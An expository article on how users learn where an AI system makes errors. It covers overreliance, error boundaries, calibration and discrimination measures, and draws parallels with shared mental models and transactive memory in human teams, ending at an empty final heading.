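# How users form accurate mental models of an AI system's limits

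## What it means to know an AI system's limits

After a few weeks with a chatbot, a translation tool or a diagnostic program, a user has some idea of which requests it handles well and which it gets wrong, and acts on that idea each time the system answers. Psychologists call this kind of internal picture a mental model. It may be accurate, crude or false, and the user's decisions will be better or worse as a result. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and machine learning study how people form mental models and how closely these match the system's real behaviour.

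Even an ordinary web search can require a user to know an AI system's limits. Late in 2025, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story that said the wife of the wrestler Hulk Hogan might sue over his death. Punwasi hadn't known Hogan was dead, so he asked Google when he had died. An AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes, appeared above the usual links and read, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." Just below it was a Daily Mail headline about the mystery surrounding Hogan's death. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (Miami Herald, 2026), which first ran in The New York Times, reports the case.

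Punwasi had to decide which of the two to believe. Google warns under every Overview that AI can make mistakes and advises readers to double-check. The advice is sound, but it appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it could not help him judge this one. He needed to know something more specific, such as whether Overviews tend to be wrong on questions about recent news.

### Mental models and error boundaries

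*Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (Holstein and Satzger, 2025) traces the idea of a mental model to Kenneth Craik's "small scale models", which people use to infer relationships and predict outcomes. A user's mental model of an AI system can include its purpose and inner workings, but beliefs about when the system is right or wrong are what matter for deciding whether to accept an answer.

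*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) defines a system's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong, as a function *f*. This function takes a case *x* and the system's output *h(x)*, and returns "true" if the output is correct and "false" if it is not. In its simplest form, the user's mental model is a second function, *m*, which returns "true" for the cases where the user trusts the system to be right. The mental model is accurate to the extent that *m* agrees with *f*.

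The input to *m* is *x′*, the features of the case that the user can see, which may differ from the features the system has. A doctor may know that a patient does not take his medication when the electronic record doesn't show this. The system may have test results that the doctor has not read. Some of the system's errors will then look arbitrary to the doctor, because he or she cannot see what distinguishes them from the correct answers.

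Reliance means acting on the system's output. Where *m* and *f* disagree, a user may accept a wrong output, which is overreliance, or reject a right one, which is underreliance. Punwasi would have over-relied if he had concluded that Hogan was alive. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour, whatever the person feels about the system. They also point out that these definitions are hard to apply to language models, since a long answer can be partly correct and a fabricated claim is written in the same fluent, confident prose as a true one. Treating reliance as a choice between accepting and rejecting is a useful simplification because it lets researchers count mistakes.

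Feedback is information, received afterward, about whether an answer was correct. Bansal and colleagues describe working with an AI as a repeated cycle: a case comes up, the system makes a recommendation, the person decides, and the person sees the result. Seeing the result gives the person a chance to correct their mental model, but outside a laboratory people often don't see it. Punwasi got his feedback by luck, from a headline on the same page. The Times story also reports that an Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, when the museum opened on 11 May 1986. Someone who asked out of curiosity and accepted that date would probably never find out it was wrong.

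### How it works, when it errs, and whether one trusts it

A user can know a lot about how a system works without knowing when it errs. Bansal and colleagues treat "How does the system work?" and "When does the system err?" as separate questions, and a diagram in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) shows why. If all possible cases are spread over a sheet of paper, one line divides the cases whose true answer is yes from those whose true answer is no, and a second line divides the cases where the model outputs yes from those where it outputs no. The errors lie between the two lines.

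Someone who understands a model's workings perfectly can predict its outputs. To find its errors, that person also needs to know the correct answers, and anyone who knew all of them would not need the model. Users instead notice that errors cluster in certain kinds of cases. For example, a person can learn that a translation program mangles idioms without knowing what a neural network is, while an engineer who built the program may not have noticed the problem.

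The two kinds of knowledge can still help each other. Holstein and Satzger imagine an engineer whose AI system flags a fault in a manufacturing process. She understands that the system reacted to a sudden drop in temperature followed by a slow rise. She also knows that the factory's windows are opened in winter, which causes this pattern without harming the product, so she overrides the alert. She could identify the trigger because she understood how the system works, but she also needed to know the factory to recognize the false alarm. Holstein and Satzger include both "how the AI reasons" and "when its outputs are reliable" in a single mental model. That seems a mistake, since a user can have either one without the other.

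Many users don't understand how an AI system makes decisions or know what kinds of errors it makes. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) describes an experiment in which people judged whether videos of blood vessels showed a stalled vessel, with help from an AI assistant. Afterwards, 72% disagreed or were unsure when asked if they understood how the assistant decided, and 72% gave the same answers when asked if they knew what types of errors it made. Most (62%) thought it erred equally often on stalled and flowing vessels, whichever version they had used, although the researchers had tuned some versions to do better on one kind. The assistant was a narrow image classifier of a kind that newer systems have since overtaken, but the finding is about the people, who learned little about its weaknesses from working through a series of cases with it.

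Trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole, whereas reliance happens case by case. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that a person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without having weighed its advice. Another person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that people also rely on AI to save time or effort. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted AI systems less than human experts but relied on the AI more, apparently because asking it was socially easier, so a questionnaire about trust would have predicted their behaviour poorly.

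Even when trust drives behaviour, it is a poor way to tell good answers from bad. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from the hypotheses that users with high trust accept more wrong answers and users with low trust reject more right ones. If these hypotheses are correct, raising a user's trust reduces underreliance but increases overreliance, and lowering it does the reverse. Knowing the error boundary avoids this tradeoff, because it makes the user readier to accept answers in some cases and more reluctant in others.

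### Why average accuracy is not enough

Average accuracy is the usual measure of how good an AI system is, and it is usually what users are told. Suppose an AI is right on 80 items out of 100. The user earns 4 cents for accepting a right answer and loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. The user can also do the item without the AI, which always gives the right result but takes enough effort that it earns nothing on balance. Bansal and colleagues paid online workers this way in their experiments, setting the penalty high to imitate decisions where mistakes have serious consequences.

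A user who accepts every answer earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents on the right ones and loses 20 × 16 = 320 cents on the wrong ones, ending with $0. A user who does every item personally also ends with $0. One who spots ten of the twenty errors and does those items personally still earns 320 cents but loses only 160, ending with $1.60. One who spots all twenty earns the full $3.20.

| What the user does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings |
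|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | $0 |
| Does every item personally | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Accepts half the items at random (on average) | 40 | 10 | $0 |
| Spots half of the errors | 80 | 10 | $1.60 |
| Spots all of the errors | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |

The AI is the same in every row. All of the money comes from knowing which answers to refuse. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues explain in a companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), that they chose the payoffs to make this true. Accepting an answer pays on average when its chance *p* of being right satisfies 4*p* > 16(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 0.8. The AI's average accuracy is exactly 0.8, so a user who knows only the average has no reason to prefer accepting to refusing on any item.

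The random-acceptance row shows the effect of a general level of trust, meaning the share of answers a user accepts without regard to which ones they are. Expected earnings are zero whether that share is 10%, 50% or 90%. Being suspicious doesn't help either, because the user forgoes 4 cents for every right answer they reject. A user who catches all twenty errors but also rejects forty right answers earns $1.60, the same as a user who catches only half the errors and rejects no right answers.

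A more accurate AI would help, but it would have to be much more accurate to make up for a user's ignorance. A user who accepts everything from a 90% accurate AI earns $2.00. The AI would have to be 96% accurate for that user to earn $3.20, the amount a fully informed user earns with the 80% accurate system.

The zeros result from the 16-cent penalty. If a wrong answer cost only 4 cents, accepting every answer would earn $2.40, and knowing exactly which answers were wrong would add 80 cents instead of $3.20. When the penalty for mistakes is small, good average accuracy may be all a user needs. The example also assumes that users working alone never make mistakes, though most people do.

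Published accuracy figures for current systems are also averages of this kind. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2, for accuracy on a test of factual knowledge. The ranking is useful for choosing between models, but much less useful for judging a particular answer from the model chosen.

There is also an average accuracy figure for Google's AI Overviews. Oumi, an AI startup, tested them for The New York Times on a standard set of hard factual questions. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that about 91% of those written with the Gemini 3 model contained the correct answer. Google objected that the question set contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Even if the figure is right, knowing it would not have helped Punwasi tell that his answer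 belonged to the other 9%.

### When the knowledge matters

Users don't need to predict errors that they can easily see. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the example of an AI that reports a path from a maze's entrance to its exit. If the AI also draws the path, the user can check it in a few seconds by tracing it. If the AI only answers "yes", the user must either trust it or solve the maze. If the drawn path runs through a wall, the user knows that this answer is bad but not whether some other path exists.

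With the payoffs above, the value of an accurate mental model depends heavily on the cost of checking. Suppose a check costs a tenth of a cent and always exposes an error. A user who checks all 100 answers spends 10 cents and earns $3.10, so even a perfect mental model would be worth only 10 cents more. But if the only way to check an answer is to redo the item, checking everything is as much work as doing everything without the AI, and earns nothing. The user can then gain from the AI only by knowing which answers to accept unchecked.

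Most work falls somewhere between, and deeper checks tend to take more effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds this into a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. A quick look catches the glaring errors. Catching the rest takes independent recomputation, outside sources or an expert's opinion, and each further bit of effort catches fewer errors than the one before. In this model, a tiny difference in skill at checking can determine whether a rational worker checks the AI's output at all. The main version assumes that the AI has the same chance of success on every task, so the worker has only an average to go on. A worker who knew where errors were likely could save the most laborious checks for those tasks.

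Research mathematics is among the fields where checking an AI system's answers takes the most effort. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes how researchers used GPT-5.4 Pro to find a counterexample in the theory of AdaBoost, a machine-learning algorithm. The result was correct, but reaching it took a great deal of human effort. That effort mostly shifted from producing arguments to verifying them, which required its own expertise. Asking the models to criticise the proposed solution reduced the number of false claims but did not catch every error.

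An Overview links to its sources, but the links only sometimes make its answer easy to check. When an Overview stated that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it linked to the organisation's own list, where a reader could find his name. For the Marley museum, it gave three links: a Facebook page that did not mention the opening, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. A reader who followed all three would still have had to look elsewhere. Webb found that only 39% of the Gemini 3 Overviews were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. Another 52% gave the correct answer but included at least one claim that those pages did not support.

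## How crews and teams are tested on what members know of one another

Members of a flight crew or surgical team have much the same problem with one another that a user has with an AI system. They act on what colleagues say and do, often with no time to check it, so they need some idea of what those colleagues know. Psychologists have been trying to measure such ideas since the early 1990s. Some study shared mental models, the knowledge of the task and of one another that team members have in common. Others study transactive memory, which is the way a group's knowledge is divided among its members, together with each member's knowledge of who knows what. The two groups of researchers have worked largely separately. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) is a meta-analysis of 65 studies, only four of which examined both.

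### Shared mental models

The idea of a shared mental model came from watching expert teams. Psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, who worked with military teams, noticed that the best ones could often coordinate without speaking. They reasoned that the members must understand the job in the same way, so each could predict what the others would do and need next. In 1993 they and a colleague proposed that an effective team shares four mental models, which cover its equipment, its task, how its members interact, and the members themselves, including each one's skills and weaknesses. Later researchers usually combine equipment and task into "taskwork", and interaction and members into "teamwork".

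Team members' knowledge of one another's strengths and weaknesses is the kind of team knowledge most like a user's understanding of where an AI system makes errors. The usual methods also measure it least well.

### How ratings become a score

People can't simply write down their mental models, so researchers reconstruct them from simpler judgements. According to *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, one of the most common methods is to have people rate how closely pairs of concepts are related. Edwards and colleagues (2006) used this method. Lim and Klein (2006) used it with 71 combat teams in the Singapore Army and describe every step in *Team mental models and team performance*.

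They first asked five military experts what makes a team of this kind effective. From the answers they drew up 14 statements about taskwork, such as "Team members are cross-trained to carry out other members' tasks", and 14 about teamwork, such as "Team members trust each other". Each soldier then rated how closely the two statements in every pair within a list were related, from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). A list of 14 statements has 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs, so each soldier made 182 ratings across the two lists.

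A program called Pathfinder turned each soldier's ratings into a network of linked statements. It treats the ratings as distances, short for closely related statements and long for unrelated ones, and keeps a direct link between two statements only if no route through other statements is shorter. In Lim and Klein's example, the distance from A to B is 1, from B to C is 3, and from A to C is 5. The route from A to C through B is 1 + 3 = 4, which is less than 5, so Pathfinder drops the direct link between A and C. This removes much of the noise in the ratings and leaves the main connections.

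To compare two soldiers' networks, the program counts the links that appear in both (*X*) and adds the number of links in each network to get a total (*T*). Their similarity is *X* / (*T* − *X*), the share of distinct links that appear in both networks. If one network has four links and the other has only three of those, then *X* is 3, *T* is 7, and the similarity is 3 / (7 − 3) = 0.75.

A team's similarity score is the average of the scores for every pair of members, which for a team of eight means 28 pairs. Lim and Klein report the pair scores for one such team, which range from 0.08 to 0.53 and average 0.27. One soldier saw things quite differently from the other seven, averaging only 0.15 with them, but the team's score doesn't show this.

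To measure accuracy, Lim and Klein used the same formula to compare each soldier's network with an expert model, then averaged the scores across the team. They built the expert model by averaging the ratings that three army captains, each with at least five years' service, gave the same pairs of statements.

The teams were ten weeks old when the soldiers gave their ratings. Average similarity was 0.20 for both taskwork and teamwork, and average accuracy was 0.20 for taskwork and 0.18 for teamwork. Two soldiers who had spent most of those ten weeks together therefore shared about a fifth of their links. The captains' average similarity with one another was much higher, at 0.71 for taskwork and 0.59 for teamwork.

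These ratings cover how ideas about teams relate to one another, not the abilities of anyone's actual teammates. One of the teamwork statements is "Team members are aware of other team members' abilities." A soldier who links it closely to "The team is highly effective" believes that such awareness matters, but the rating doesn't show whether he has it, and he could match the captains' network exactly without knowing which of his teammates can read a map.

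Some medical researchers ask team members about specific tasks. In *Assessing the similarity of mental models of operating room team members*, staff put the 20 tasks of an upcoming case in order and marked which part of the team was responsible for each. If one person places a task third and another eighth, they are five places apart out of a possible 19, so their similarity on that task is 1 − 5/19, or about 0.74. A study of trauma teams, *Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training produce comparable improvements*, gives two members a 1 if they name the same person as responsible for a task and a 0 if they don't. Scores like these measure whether people expect the same colleague to act, but not whether that colleague is able to do the task.

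### Agreement and accuracy

Mathieu and colleagues tested whether similar mental models help a team in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000). They had 56 two-person teams of undergraduates fly missions in a combat simulation on a personal computer. Each student separately rated pairs of concepts, and the researchers compared the two resulting networks. Teams whose members had more similar models, whether of the task or of the team, worked together better and got better results. Working together better accounted for the whole benefit, since similarity did not further predict mission results once the researchers took account of how well a team coordinated, cooperated and communicated.

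In Lim and Klein's harder test, held three weeks after the ratings, each team spent a day on a jungle circuit carrying out six tasks, such as laying an ambush and evacuating casualties, while trained assessors rated the team's efficiency and the quality of its work. Performance correlated at 0.29 with the similarity of members' taskwork models and at 0.42 with the accuracy of those models, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For teamwork models, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.23.

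In a regression that includes both measures and allows for differences between the three battalions, similarity has a weight of 0.32 and accuracy only 0.19. This reverses the earlier order, in which accuracy appeared to matter more, at least for taskwork. Teams whose members had similar taskwork models also tended to have accurate ones (the correlation was 0.57), so the two effects are hard to separate with only 71 teams.

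Part of that overlap is logical, since if every member's model matches the expert's, the members' models must also match one another. The reverse doesn't hold, because a whole team can share the same mistake. As Mathieu and colleagues put it in 2000, "Similarity does not equal quality." Lim and Klein describe how a team with shared but mistaken priorities might work smoothly towards a secondary goal, with little conflict. That sounds worse than open disagreement, which would at least give someone a reason to ask who was right.

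If this account is correct, having similar mental models should help team members most when those models are accurate. Lim and Klein looked for this pattern but did not find it, though they note that such interactions are notoriously hard to detect. A 2005 laboratory study by Mathieu and colleagues did find it for teamwork models, with the best results in teams whose members shared good models.

Pooling the studies also doesn't clearly show whether similarity or accuracy is more strongly related to team performance. The meta-analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus covers 3,738 groups and about 18,000 people. After correction for measurement error, the correlation with team performance is 0.30 for similarity and 0.34 for accuracy, and the margins of error overlap heavily. These figures don't support a claim as strong as the consensus Kwei-Narh describes in *Team Performance in Dynamic Settings*,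 that accuracy, rather than similarity, is what matters for performance.

Whether team members need accurate models or only matching ones probably depends on what the models are about. Soldiers entering a building must agree on who goes first, but it may make little difference who that is. *Adaptive Team Performance* did not score accuracy at all, because its task had "no one correct way to work". But the range of an enemy's weapon is a fact, as are the weaknesses of a colleague or an AI system, and agreeing on something false doesn't help. If all the doctors on a ward believe that a diagnostic program never misses a fracture, their agreement does nothing for the patients whose fractures it misses, and nobody on the ward is likely to question the program.

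The value of an accuracy score depends on the expert used as the standard. *Estimating the Accuracy of Team Mental Models Through Transition-Phase Information-Sharing* criticizes the usual method for comparing teams with an expert on a fixed set of concepts, because teams may discuss matters that the expert's model leaves out. For example, a soldier who knew something important that was missing from Lim and Klein's 14 statements got no credit for it.

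Some of the apparent benefit of good mental models may come from having members with higher cognitive ability. *Team Composition, Cognition, and Effectiveness* (2010) studied 67 three-person teams and found that those with higher average cognitive ability had more similar and more accurate mental models. Such teams also tend to perform better. Munoz Galvez (2014), in *Mental Models and the Acquisition of a Complex Skill*, cites a meta-analysis that puts the correlation between ability and team performance at 0.29.

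Munoz Galvez's own experiment suggests another reason for caution. In it, 243 people played a search-and-rescue simulation both alone, performing every role, and in teams of three with specialised roles. Mental models predicted performance about equally well in both settings, although Munoz Galvez had expected them to predict it less well in teams. Since a person playing alone has no teammates to understand, an accurate model may help a team largely by helping each member do the job, and only partly by helping members anticipate one another.

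Results are less consistent outside the laboratory. *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models* (Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger, 2005) measured two kinds of shared mental model among 306 air traffic controllers and compared them with safety and efficiency records from 47 airports. Neither kind had a significant linear relationship with safety or efficiency, but the two in combination predicted these outcomes.

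### Transactive memory

The psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues introduced the idea of transactive memory in 1985, in a chapter on close relationships, and Wegner developed it further in 1987. A group can remember far more than any of its members if each person keeps some of the knowledge and knows who has the rest. A designer who can't explain a hardware fault doesn't need to learn electronics if she knows which colleague to ask. Members maintain this system by learning what the others know, passing new information to the person whose subject it is, and going back to that person when they need it.

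A team that is wrong about who knows what can make both of the errors that users make with AI systems. It can rely on a member who doesn't know the answer and pass over one who does. Even when the team is right, its knowledge is fairly crude, because it matches people to topics and not to individual cases. Members may know that a colleague handles tax without knowing which tax questions she gets wrong.

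In 1995 Liang, Moreland and Argote tested whether people build such directories by learning a job together. Some groups trained together for an electronics assembly task, while in others the members trained individually and came together only for the task. Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that the groups that trained together were better at remembering and applying what they had learned, and that they coordinated and performed better.

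According to an annotated bibliography from UC San Diego, Liang and colleagues inferred transactive memory from several related signs rather than measuring anyone's directory directly, and these signs accounted statistically for the benefit of joint training. The experiment is good evidence that training together helps, but weaker evidence about why. People who learn a task side by side see who is good at what, but they may also develop a shared mental model by picking up a common way of doing the task.

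### Lewis's questionnaire

Laboratory measures like these are impractical in a working company, so Lewis (2003), in *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*, developed a 15-item questionnaire and tried it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 consulting teams of business students and 27 teams from technology companies. Members rate their team on three things: specialisation (how much they know different things), credibility (how far they believe one another's knowledge is reliable) and coordination (how smoothly they work together).

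Many studies of transactive memory now use Lewis's scale, and researchers have adapted such questionnaires to AI partners. But as Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) point out in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, the scale measures beliefs about the team, not who actually knows what.

This matters most for credibility ratings, which record a team's confidence in its expert, not whether the expert is right. Suppose two consulting teams are equally confident in their tax experts. One expert is excellent, and the other is working from rules that changed last year, which nobody has noticed. Both teams give the same high rating. A third team has an equally outdated expert but has begun to doubt him. It gives a lower rating than the second team, although it knows more about its own weak point.

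Confidence in a colleague may still be well founded, since people who work together see some of each other's mistakes. In the 2010 meta-analysis, transactive memory correlated at 0.42 with objective measures of performance, such as scores in a simulation, so the correlation isn't only due to teams rating themselves highly. (The correlation with ratings by supervisors and others was 0.50.) But success can also lead a team to rate its members as credible, even if their knowledge didn't cause that success.

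Questionnaires about shared mental models have a similar weakness. In one study that DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus describe, members rated statements such as "We understand each other", but a team can agree with that and be wrong. Their 2010 paper, *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, compared ways of measuring across 23 studies. Every type of measure had some relationship with performance, but only methods that capture how knowledge is organised, as Pathfinder does, predicted how well members worked together. *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* adds that methods based on structure usually start from a detailed analysis of the task, so researchers can compare a team's answers with an expert's.

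Researchers have not settled whether transactive memory matters more to a team than shared mental models. The 2010 meta-analysis seemed to show that it does. The 2017 update by Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues included 128 studies, nearly twice as many, and in it shared mental models mattered more for performance.

| Correlation | 2010 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mental models with performance | 0.32 | 0.39 |
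| Transactive memory with performance | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Shared mental models with how members work together | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Transactive memory with how members work together | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The update added newer studies to the original set, so the newer ones must have found a considerably weaker link between transactive memory and performance to bring the average down from 0.44 to 0.29. Both kinds of knowledge are associated with better teamwork, but their ranking was not robust.

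### Checking the directory

Researchers can also test whether people are right about what their colleagues know. Austin did this in *Transactive memory in organizational groups* (2003), a study of established groups at a large clothing and sporting goods company. Austin treated a group's transactive memory as a combination of how much its members know in total, how specialised they are, whether they agree on who knows what, and whether they are right about it. *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* also distinguishes between a shared directory of who knows what and an accurate one.

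Members can agree completely about who knows what and still be wrong. If all five members of a group name Ana as the person to ask about import rules, but Ben is the one who knows them, their consensus on that entry is perfect and all five are wrong. Neither Lewis's credibility items nor any measure of agreement would expose the mistake, so someone has to find out what Ana and Ben know.

Austin's groups performed better when their transactive memory was more developed, both for knowledge of the task and for relationships outside the group. Of all these methods, Austin's measure of accuracy comes closest to what an AI user needs, because it compares beliefs about someone's knowledge with the knowledge itself. But it assesses accuracy by topic, so it does not show which individual answers to doubt.

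### What the methods assume about a teammate

All of these measurements rely on a teammate's abilities staying fairly stable. Lim and Klein collected their ratings three weeks before the jungle test, from soldiers who were to stay in the same teams for two years. Getting to know a colleague's abilities is worthwhile under those conditions. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues cite a 1989 study of flight crews in which a history of flying together contributed to a crew's shared understanding and communication. That history would matter little if a co-pilot's skills changed from one flight to the next.

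People usually learn and forget gradually. An accountant who understood tax on Friday will still understand it on Monday. When a team replaces a member, the others can see that someone new has arrived and that they have to learn what that person knows. But a company can replace the model behind an AI system overnight and keep the same name and interface, so users may not notice that they have to start learning again.

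A directory also depends on people being able to say what they don't know. Colleagues build much of it by talking about what they have done before and what they would rather leave to someone else. An engineer who gets a question about contract law can say she has no idea and suggest a colleague in the legal department. The person asking then corrects the directory before the wrong entry does any harm. People sometimes bluff, and some don't realise how little they know. But if a teammate answered every question with the same assurance, the others could learn the limits of his knowledge only from the mistakes they noticed.

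## How a user's knowledge of an AI system is measured

*The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) quotes someone who uses generative AI at work and says that it "always acts as if it knows everything, even when it doesn't". This user clearly knows something about the system's limits, but it is hard to tell how much. Researchers can ask users what they know, have them predict when the AI will be right, or watch what they do with its answers. The results often disagree, partly because each method also measures things other than knowledge.

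### Asking users what they know

Mahir Akgun and Sacip Toker applied the idea of transactive memory to generative AI in a questionnaire called TMS-GenAI. They introduced it in *Cultural Variations in Human-AI Partnership*, with samples of 437 people in Türkiye and 476 in the United States. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, to identify the questionnaire's main dimensions. They describe this work as a first phase, to be followed by proper validation. Factor analysis can't show that people with high scores know more about the AI.

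*When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) uses a version of Lewis's scale with 27 statements, which people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ten are about the person's own mind, such as "I am smart." Three are about credibility, a category from Lewis's original scale, and include "I trust that the information provided by the Generative AI tool is credible." As with the original scale, agreement shows confidence in a partner, whether or not that confidence is warranted.

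Only one statement comes close to measuring whether users know where the tool makes errors: "I know which topics or tasks I should rely on" the tool for. But someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot is good at legal citations could strongly agree with it.

Akgun and Toker collected answers to the questionnaire from 917 college students in the United States and Türkiye. They also asked whether the students had thought critically while using AI for an academic task, for example by assessing the reliability of its output. Students who said yes had to pick the tactics they had used. The researchers dropped 26 people who failed this check, leaving 891 (645 in the United States and 246 in Türkiye). Credibility ratings had almost no correlation with the answers (0.027). The strongest correlation (0.173) was with a group of statements about dividing work with the AI, including the one about knowing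 when to rely on it.

In a statistical model of one survey's data, students who were more familiar with AI were more likely to report critical thinking, but only because they also divided up the work more deliberately and reworked the AI's drafts more. The survey was done only once, so it can't show which came first. Students also reported both their own familiarity and their own critical thinking, and a student who says she checked the AI's output may have checked it badly.

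Surveys can easily fail to separate different kinds of confidence. Akgun and Toker also asked students to rate their confidence in themselves, in the AI, and in their own ability to judge its output. The answers were similar enough that they combined them into one score, although its reliability was only 0.62. An earlier survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues asked about particular tasks done with AI. It found that confidence in the AI was associated with less critical thinking, and self-confidence with more. Akgun and Toker suggest that people separate these kinds of confidence less when describing a general tendency.

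Interviews allow more specific answers. Meske and colleagues interviewed 14 knowledge workers who regularly used generative AI, for 29 minutes on average, and sorted their answers into categories from transactive memory. The workers had some idea of what the AI was good at, but felt that it learned about their expertise only within a single chat. They directed the work, and one compared the relationship to that of boss and employee. They thought the AI had expertise but still checked its output, which they felt less need to do with human colleagues.

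Several interviewees described a rough error boundary. They trusted the AI to improve the wording of a text whose content they had already checked, but not to supply new facts. On scientific facts, one said, it was "always wrong somewhere". A researcher can learn much more from this statement than from a credibility rating, because it makes a testable claim about a kind of task. Taken literally, the claim is surely false of current models. The interviews recorded what people believed without testing it, and the sample consisted of frequent users. *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026), a classroom study, also starts from transactive memory.

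### Asking users to predict

In a prediction test, the user predicts whether the AI will get a question right, and the researcher compares the prediction with what the AI did. For example, participants in Anthis, Cha and colleagues' *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) earned 10 cents each time they correctly predicted whether an AI tool would succeed in drawing a diagram. Users who predict before seeing the answer have to draw on their knowledge of the AI, while those who have already seen it may simply notice a mistake.

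Users can also state how likely the AI is to be right. Calibration is how closely these stated chances match the actual share of right answers. To measure it, a researcher groups together all the answers to which the user gave the same or a similar chance, and calculates

calibration error = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*r*ₖ − *p*ₖ|

where *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k*, *N* is the total number of answers, *r*ₖ is the share of the group that was right, and *p*ₖ is the average chance the user gave. An error of 0 means that the stated chances were correct on average in every group.

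Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It gets only 4 of the 20 questions involving dates right, but 76 of the other 80. Lena knows only that the AI is 80% accurate, so she gives every answer an 80% chance of being right. Tom has noticed that the AI does badly on dates and knows how badly. Maya has noticed this too, but is much too pessimistic about the AI in general.

| | Lena | Tom | Maya |
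|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance, 80 other questions | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| Stated chance, 20 date questions | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Average stated chance when the AI is right | 80% | 91% | 58% |
| Average stated chance when the AI is wrong | 80% | 35% | 20% |

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and it is separate from calibration. Lena cannot tell which answers are wrong, even though her calibration is perfect. Maya discriminates exactly as well as Tom does, despite her poor calibration. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) draws the same distinction for the confidence that AI models report in their own answers. On some sets of questions, that confidence is about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

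A user needs both. In the earlier example, a user gains 4 cents for accepting a right answer and loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, so accepting an answer pays only if its chance of being right is above 80%. Tom accepts the 80 answers that don't involve dates and earns $2.40. Lena breaks even whatever she does. Maya thinks no answer reaches 80%, so she refuses them all and also earns nothing. She would do as well as Tom if someone told her to raise her estimates.

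One measure of discrimination is resolution, which is how much the share of right answers varies between the groups that the user's ratings create. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, score people's judgements separately on resolution and calibration error. The usual formula for resolution is Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × (*r*ₖ − *r*)², where *r* is the overall share of right answers. In the example, it gives 0 for Lena and 0.09 for both Tom and Maya.

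If users only say "right" or "wrong", researchers can borrow from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people checking AI-assisted work. The hit rate *H* is the share of the AI's errors that the user catches. The false alarm rate *FA* is the share of its right answers that the user wrongly rejects. Discrimination is then

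*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*FA*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If Tom rejects all the answers about dates, he catches 16 of the 20 errors (*H* = 0.80) and rejects 4 of the 80 right answers (*FA* = 0.05). His *d*′ is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. Lena can only reject answers at random, so on average her two rates are equal and her *d*′ is 0.

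A second quantity, the criterion, shows how ready a user is to suspect an error:

*c* = −½ [Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*FA*)]

Tom's criterion is 0.40. A more suspicious user might catch 19 of the 20 errors but also reject 16 right answers. This user has the same *d*′ as Tom, about 2.5, but a criterion of −0.40. With a 16-cent penalty, the two earn the same amount. If the penalty rises to 40 cents, Tom earns $1.44 and the suspicious user earns $2.16. How suspicious a user should be therefore depends on the size of the penalty, even if the user's knowledge stays the same.

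A test that counts only the errors people catch gives full marks to someone who rejects everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends including true but surprising statements among the errors and penalising people who change those statements. Measuring how well people distinguish errors from correct answers also requires many answers. If the AI makes only ten errors, catching one more raises the hit rate by ten percentage points, and *d*′, a common measure of this ability, has no finite value when the hit rate or false-alarm rate is exactly 0 or 1.

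### What people expect an AI to score

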